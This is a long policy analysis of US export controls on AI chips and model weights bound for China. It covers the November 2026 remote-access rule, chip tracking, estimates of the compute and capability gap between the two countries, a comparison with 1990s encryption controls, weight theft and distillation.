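The administration's defenders call the H200 decision bargaining, although it looks like defection. According to ArcaMax, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed a bill to limit such licences and endorsed a post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". A president who could not relax the controls could not offer to do so in exchange for a concession.

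The bargaining argument is fairly strong for the H20, whose sale Lutnick publicly tied to the supply of magnets. It is weaker for the H200, because the most visible return was tariff revenue and a buyer that restricts its own imports is unlikely to offer much for permission to buy. Neither sale required China to accept limits on how it develops or uses AI. By contrast, when the United States offered China reactor technology in the 1990s, it obtained promises about Chinese nuclear exports to other countries.

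Still, the relaxation differs from the usual defection, in which one member takes sales that another has refused. French companies, for example, sold the Soviet Union machine tools after Japanese companies had turned down the orders. No ally makes a rival to the H200, so Nvidia's sales did not undercut another member's refusal. The damage to the coalition is more indirect, because Washington wants the Dutch government to restrict more of ASML's sales, and the Dutch can fairly ask why ASML should give up its Chinese customers while Nvidia pursues them.

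### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS then tightened the controls on chips outside China. Its new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies compute above the threshold.

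BIS attached the requirement to the chip and its intended use, so it did not have to treat remote access as an export. It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do so. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would grant that power, but the bill was not yet law when the rule came out.

A total of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at roughly 36,000 each. The table compares the main TPP limits, including the AI Diffusion Rule's small-buyer allowance, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes.

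| Rule | TPP limit | What it measures | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4,800 | One chip, above which strict controls apply | 0.3 |
| January 2025, never enforced | 26,900,000 | One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 1,700 |
| January 2026 | 21,000 | One chip, below which China may get a licence | 1.3 |
| November 2026 | 12,000,000 | A data centre's service to Chinese and other listed companies | 760 |

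A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to compete with the largest laboratories of 2026, but it is still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed. At that rate, 760 H100s would take about five months to train the same model.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Chips split this way would be of limited help for training one large model but would work well for answering users, so the threshold is likely to restrict training more than everyday service. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to *US curbs China's remote access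 to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not obtain one will "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new chips. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

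The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company will therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install nearby without one. The US government may trust American companies more, and can punish them more easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

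The five governments have reason to resent the rule, and two of them had already acted against diversion. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Its ministers said at the time that Singapore was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits under its strategic trade law to export or tranship American AI chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the day BIS announced that chips for Singapore would need a licence.

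Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and further licensing requirements. The United States can impose these without their cooperation, but it needs local police to enter a warehouse, as it did when its agents inspected Megaspeed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without prior public comment, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi. It distanced itself from the text, stating in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to enforce it. The rule also formally repealed the Biden-era licensing requirement for some model weights.

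### Inspectors and chip tracking

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, roughly 4 percent of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia servers. That budget paid for licensing and enforcement for all dual-use goods, and in mid-2025 one officer was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. According to the joint statement, the Trump administration has increased fines in export cases eighteenfold over its predecessor. This shows that BIS can punish offenders, but it doesn't show what share of them BIS catches.

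Officials verify some exports by visiting the buyer. A visit can show whether the servers are there that day, but the owner can move them afterwards, and inspections inside China need the Chinese government's cooperation. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* identifies the inability to track chips at scale as the main reason they still reach banned destinations. The Chip Security Act, which has cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require stronger tracking and make companies report suspected diversion. The committee reported that Mast argued for the bill by saying exporters need confidence that the chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

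One way to track a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends a random message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

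The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another place. It also cannot locate an offline chip, though a chip going offline might prompt an inspection. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers can choose to install, but it opposes mandatory remote off switches, which it says hackers could exploit. Tracking also gives Beijing a reason to discourage purchases. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers in other countries may also worry about being tracked and look for another supplier, although Huawei has few chips to spare for now.

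Location checks would not detect chip rental, because a rented chip stays at the location listed in its export papers. For rented chips, BIS depends on the data centre's operator to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and to give up revenue by refusing those owned by a company in China.

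## How far a shortage of chips has held back Chinese AI

Smuggling, rental and licensed sales have eased China's shortage of AI chips without ending it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China had about 10 percent of the world's compute but 18 percent of its AI chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

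By these figures, the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, uses the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The Chinese share is probably less certain than the American one. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A smuggled chip leaves Taiwan with another country on its papers, and a Huawei chip made in China may never pass through Taiwan.

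### One large site in Inner Mongolia

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could draw. They assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with chips it had sold about four months earlier. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

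Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China as a whole has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, and it spreads its chips more thinly. Horinger had taken only about a tenth of all the 910Cs sold, and at least two other Chinese sites are probably as big. Comparing single sites is still useful for training, because a single large run is easiest on chips in one place.

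Horinger grew more than fourfold between June 2025 and August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects slower growth after that, to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

China is much less short of electricity and buildings than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The American lead is a little over two to one, compared with seven to one in AI compute. Inefficient chips use up some of China's advantage in power, though. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, perhaps three times what Nvidia's B200 systems need.

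### The gap between models in months

The most careful comparisons of Chinese and American models come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI runs many models on the same tests and estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the results. A model that scores 400 points higher on its scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI then finds the American model with the same ability as a Chinese one and compares their release dates.

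CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this method to a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier assessment. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested whether a model from Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, could break into simulated networks.

| Source | Ability tested | Chinese model | US equivalent | Gap |
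|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | Leading models of about August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyberattack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

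The gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Public tests are now too easy to separate the best models, and developers may have trained on the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

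Moonshot likewise said that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent in a joint American and British assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, while the top US models averaged 76 percent. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at these skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The difference in scores may suggest a lag of years, but it partly reflects a jump in American scores that spring.

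Other estimates are both lower and higher. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for its four-month figure, while Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports that new tests by Artificial Analysis suggest Chinese open-weight models are weaker than people had thought. The fairest range seems to be four to eight months, lower for cyberattack and higher for general ability.

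CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public tests to check that it was running the model properly. A bigger problem is that all these comparisons use models outsiders can test, so they leave out whatever American laboratories have built but not released. They also provide little information about the closed models of ByteDance, one of China's richest AI companies.

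### Serving users and running experiments

The shortage has not kept Chinese companies from serving the public. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But a short chat takes little compute, and an AI agent that works for hours on a program can use hundreds of times as much. As customers move from chatbots to agents, the same chips can serve far fewer people.

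Chinese developers say that serving users leaves them too little compute for research. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, "whereas we are stretched thin". Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders tempering expectations that month. A few weeks before the conference, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute.

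Executives who want more chips have an incentive to complain about a shortage. But Wang reports that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly because they can use much more compute there, so the extra compute presumably matters to them. The effects of a shortage would not appear in benchmark scores for a year or two, because the experiments that researchers couldn't run would have taken that long to improve models.

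### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of compute should delay an outsider. Suppose the outsider has k times less compute than the leader, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, the outsider's compute is worth g^t times what it was at the start. It reaches the leader's original capability when g^t = k, so the delay is:

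t = ln k / ln g

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that g is about 6. According to Epoch AI, whose capabilities index takes the same approach, researchers first place models that took different tests on a single scale of ability. They then compare ability with training compute to see how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software.

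With k = 10 and g = 6, the delay is 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years. If the outsider's compute also triples each year, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year, and the delay falls to 2.30 / 2.89, or about 0.8 years.

| Leader's advantage in compute (k) | Delay if the outsider's compute is fixed | Delay if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the US and China) | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
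| 14 (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of compute, each further restriction adds less time than officials might expect. Halving China's compute would add about five months if its compute were fixed, or about three months if it were tripling every year.

The formula's most important assumption is that the outsider gets the same algorithmic gains as the leader at the same time. If American laboratories kept their methods secret and Chinese efficiency improved only threefold a year, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of 2.1 years instead of 1.3. The formula also assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model. A Chinese laboratory that puts a larger share of its chips into a single run faces a smaller k than the national totals imply. Some methods may also work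 well only at a scale the outsider cannot reach.

China's compute may no longer triple every year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese investment in AI infrastructure will double in 2026, to $139 billion, but grow by only about 30 percent in yuan in 2027. Better chips will provide more compute for the same money, though probably not enough to triple the total. If American compute grows faster than Chinese compute, k rises and the lag lengthens.

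For k = 7, the formula predicts a lag of 8 to 13 months, while the lag measured in the tests was 4 to 8. The measured lag may be shorter because Chinese laboratories choose their runs well or train on the outputs of American models, or because the tests overstate their models' abilities. With so many rough inputs, the agreement is about as close as one could hope for.

### What it would take to deny a single training run

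Efficiency gains also make a single training run harder to block. Suppose a model close to the frontier takes 10^26 operations to train. About 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could finish in three months, using roughly 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggling to legal purchases and domestic production implies that China had almost 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The run would use less than 2 percent of them. Horinger alone could finish it in about 36 days, or 72 if Huawei's chips were half as efficient in practice.

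Controls can still prevent a small user from completing a 10^26-operation run. A company that rented 760 H100s, roughly the most that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence, would need more than ten years to finish one. Denying such a run to all of China would require removing nearly all the chips already there.

If runs of this size are enough to stay close to the frontier, that weakens one argument for the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* defends them on the grounds that advanced AI needs exponentially growing compute. It notes that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that experts thought a run might take millions by 2030. Some runs may well become that large, but a laboratory does not need one to match what the leaders could do several months earlier.

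However, the calculation covers only the training of one finished model. It leaves out the large expense of the many experiments researchers need to discover how to train such a model cheaply. An outsider that can copy the method saves most of that expense.

### Whether compute will matter more or less

Supporters of the controls expect compute to matter more as AI systems take over AI research. A laboratory can hire only so many good researchers, but it can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, and each needs more chips for experiments. A laboratory with seven times the compute might then improve its methods faster, which would break the formula's main assumption. Suppose American methods improved sixfold a year and Chinese methods fourfold, and no methods leaked between the two countries. After two years, China's sevenfold disadvantage would have grown to nearly sixteenfold.

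The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will worsen as demand rises. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Adding them to the 1.9 million H100-equivalents above would multiply China's stock by 2.6 and, by the formula, shorten its lag by about four months. Domestic chips will not fill the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

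But China's lag has shrunk while the controls have been in force. The German broadcaster DW says China has cut it from as much as five years to a few months by concentrating on cheap open models built on "good enough" technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* concludes that restrictions might buy time but "are not a grand strategy".

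Both sides may be right about different things. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach last year's capability, and copying reduces it further, so an outsider can stay close behind with few chips. Neither helps it much to get ahead, or to run millions of agents once it has a good model. If automated research begins to speed up sharply, a six-month lag could mean a much larger gap in ability than it does today. That possibility is the best argument for the controls, but it depends on AI research being limited mainly by compute and on laboratories keeping their discoveries secret, which they have rarely managed to do for long.

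### What China might have had without the controls

Some of the gap between Chinese and American AI would probably exist even without the controls. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, yet its models trail the best Chinese ones. The size of the gap therefore does not measure the effect of the controls, just as the Soviet lag in computers did not measure the effect of CoCom.

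A lack of money is probably one cause of the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes it to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rhodium Group estimates that investment in the whole Chinese build-out is 15 to 20 percent of American investment. China has about 14 percent as much compute as America, only slightly below its share of investment, so Chinese companies arguably have about as much compute as they paid for.

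However, the argument depends on spending being unaffected by the shortage, and companies spend less when they cannot buy what they want. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A profitable hedge fund backed DeepSeek, so Liang's experience may not have been typical.

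The formula gives rough limits on the controls' effect. If, without the controls, China had had 20 percent as much compute as the United States, k would have been 5 instead of 7. With compute tripling yearly, that would have saved China a little over one month. If Chinese companies had invested enough to have half as much compute as the United States, k would have been 2 and the saving about five months. The second figure rests on a guess about investment, and both ignore any efficiency gains that the shortage encouraged.

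Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Beijing's priorities, as well as chip shortages, have steered Chinese developers towards goals other than building the most capable general model. Beijing also kept out many of the H200s that Washington had approved. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until October 2023 and the much slower H20 until April 2025, so the Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 don't show what a complete cutoff would do.

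A stricter test of the controls began in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Chinese laboratories had stayed close to the frontier by using smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three that month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, supporters of the controls will have better evidence than they have now, but it will be hard to tell how much of the added lag came from losing chips and how much from losing the outputs of American models.

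## Encryption software and model weights

An American laboratory can refuse to sell its model weights to a Chinese competitor, but the competitor may still get a copy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit in a one-terabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. In the 1990s the United States tried to control exports of another kind of file, strong encryption software.

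### Keys, books and disks

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then gave the Commerce Department responsibility for commercial encryption and let companies export 56-bit products if they submitted plans to add key recovery, which would give the authorities a way to obtain the key.

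In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Its machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would need to try every key.

| Key length | Export rule | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Generally exportable in the 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | Exportable from late 1996, with a key-recovery plan | 9 days |
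| 64 bits | Wassenaar's limit for mass-market products from December 1998 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | Exportable to most buyers from January 2000, after a review | About 10^20 years |

The rules were hard to apply to a program that its author gave away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Someone posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. A version released the next year used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. The US government investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

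Exporting encryption software on a disk required a licence, but exporting the same code in a printed book did not. The State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but refused permission for a disk containing the book's code. In 1997, Zimmermann's company used this distinction to export a new version of PGP. It printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, in books of more than 6,000 pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

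Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed, by two votes to one, that officials could not make Bernstein get a licence before publishing. The appeal court then withdrew that decision so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The litigation added to the pressure on the controls but left no binding appeal ruling that they were unconstitutional.

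### Competitors in 35 countries

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, and the paper rated foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products, not sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American software still dominated world markets. But an advisory committee to the president cited Brokat, a German company, as a competitor the controls had created. Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four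 years it had half the European market, and encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue.

Most of this competition came from the United States' partners in the supplier regime, whereas China's armed drones came from outside the missile regime. Of the 35 countries on the list, 26 belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Britain and Germany, which had the most products. These members also controlled encryption exports to some extent, but several were more lenient than the United States.

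In December 1998 Wassenaar's members agreed to decontrol encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products of up to 64 bits, but to control stronger mass-market software. Until then the regime's list had exempted all mass-market encryption software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by opponents of the controls, expressed concern that the agreement might reverse some of the recent liberalisation. The members kept one exemption, for freely available software, so a program like PGP faced fewer obstacles than a commercial product with the same cipher.

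The compromise lasted about a year. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption with keys of any length, and it issued the regulations in January 2000. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, lists the remaining controls as a review before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Authors could publish source code online if they notified the government. Congress had been considering bills to loosen the controls but took no further action on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

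### What the encryption controls achieved

The controls kept strong encryption out of the products that most people abroad used. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version elsewhere. In August 1995 a French student broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 computers. Foreign users generally had to wait until 2000 for an American browser with strong encryption by default, about five years after the web became popular.

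American customers were affected too. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency acknowledged in their study that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

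American intelligence agencies presumably read more foreign messages because of the weak defaults, but the records that would show how much they learned are secret. Their best-prepared targets could avoid the defaults by installing PGP or buying a foreign product, so the controls worked mainly on people who used whatever encryption came with their computers. That may have been quite useful to the agencies, since many officials and criminals are careless, but the controls did not keep strong encryption from any government that wanted it.

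### Classification 4E091

In January 2025 BIS added AI model weights to the US control list as classification 4E091, part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), a law firm's summary, the classification covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations on chips subject to US export controls. BIS would normally refuse a licence to export these weights, but companies could send them without one to 18 low-risk countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies from those countries could also receive the weights elsewhere without a licence, except in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

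Few American laboratories wanted to sell their weights to anyone the rule excluded, since the weights are their most valuable property. The rule's security requirements would have changed more than its limits on sales. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from a database of AI laws, companies storing the weights in many foreign data centres would have had to vet staff, use dedicated machines, and restrict any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

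The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on American chips. A Chinese company that trained a sufficiently large model in a rented Malaysian data centre would have needed a licence to send the weights home. But the rule explicitly allowed anyone to publish weights, so the company could have avoided the licence by posting the file online for anyone to download, including in China.

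BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The previous year NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had advised the government to monitor open-weight models and keep the option of restricting later ones. US export regulations also generally exclude published information, though in the 1990s the government refused to apply that exclusion to encryption software. The exemption initially made little difference, because Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024 had taken only about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the threshold.

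*The Open Weight Paradox* adds a constitutional reason, but overstates it by writing that courts have consistently protected computer code as speech. Karn lost his case in a lower court, the appeal court withdrew its ruling for Bernstein, and judges who accept that code is speech have still let governments regulate what it does. Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the author meant. A publisher of weights might still win, but the law is unsettled.

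Officials can apply a training-compute threshold before anyone knows how capable a model is, but a fixed number becomes outdated, as it did for supercomputers. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3. BIS instead planned to raise the threshold, so that the rule would not control closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones. This was sensible, since controlling a model that is worse than a free one achieves nothing, but it also meant that a Chinese developer could narrow the American control by publishing a better open-weight model.

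### From January 2025 to the repeal

The requirement never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the policy, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department did not repeal the rule, and GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found a year later that it was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the press release was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The November 2026 regulation on rented chips removed 4E091, Morrison Foerster reports.

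American law now has no export control written specifically for model weights. General export law still applies to weights that a company has not published, but not to published ones. An American company needs a licence to send unpublished weights to an organisation on the Entity List, such as Huawei or Z.ai, to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to a recipient it knows will use the model to develop weapons of mass destruction. Theft of trade secrets is a crime regardless of export rules.

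A foreign customer also generally doesn't need a licence to use an American model that stays on its developer's computers. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that BIS has long held that letting foreigners use hosted software is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. The November rule narrows this position for data centres that serve Chinese companies, but it regulates the supply of chips, not a model's answers.

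### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a leading American laboratory. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets while working secretly with Chinese companies. He stole information about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, which would help a competitor train models but does not include a model.

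*2028* (2026), an essay by the American laboratory Anthropic, argues for tighter controls on China. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by using smuggled and rented chips and copying the outputs of American models. It does not mention stolen weights. A known theft would have supported Anthropic's argument, so the omission suggests that theft has not been a major source of Chinese progress. This is weak evidence, though, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer not to disclose one.

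Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied for testing. Both companies had given outsiders a copy, which laboratories rarely do with their best models. State intelligence services have more resources than either leaker, and RAND researchers warned in 2024 that AI companies could not yet expect to withstand attacks by the most capable of these services.

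Stealing a model would matter most while it was new. Chinese models trail the best public American ones by roughly four to eight months, so stealing a released model would give a Chinese laboratory a one-time gain of about that much. Stealing an unreleased model would give a larger gain. But to avoid falling behind again, the laboratory would have to keep stealing models or learn enough from the copy to build its own successor.

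### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission, usually through accounts that hide the competitor's identity.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had used distillation to train Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model. SiliconANGLE reported strong suspicions of distillation on an industrial scale, but said there was no evidence that K3 had learned from Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted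 model.

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, which have not published the account records that would let outsiders check it. *2028* also cites Chinese sources, which are harder to dismiss. A former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese laboratories used distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data, and an article in a state-owned publication called it the industry's "back door". The practice therefore seems likely to be common, although nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from it.

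The volume of data suggests a limit to what distillation can provide. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. Answers from a leading model can be far more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools. But a laboratory has to build the underlying model with its own chips, and Anthropic itself says that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute.

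Anthropic argues that closing off chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. The formula used earlier for compute shortages gives a delay, at that ratio, of about 10 months if Chinese compute triples every year and 16 months if it doesn't grow. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible. A 24-month lead would also require Chinese laboratories to fall behind in methods, but blocking distillation would not stop them from reading published research or hiring people who know the methods.

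### What companies refuse to sell

Ordinary access to a hosted model requires no export licence, so the developer usually decides whom to serve. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms headquartered in China or another restricted region. Anthropic's head of national security testified that no other frontier company had gone that far (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

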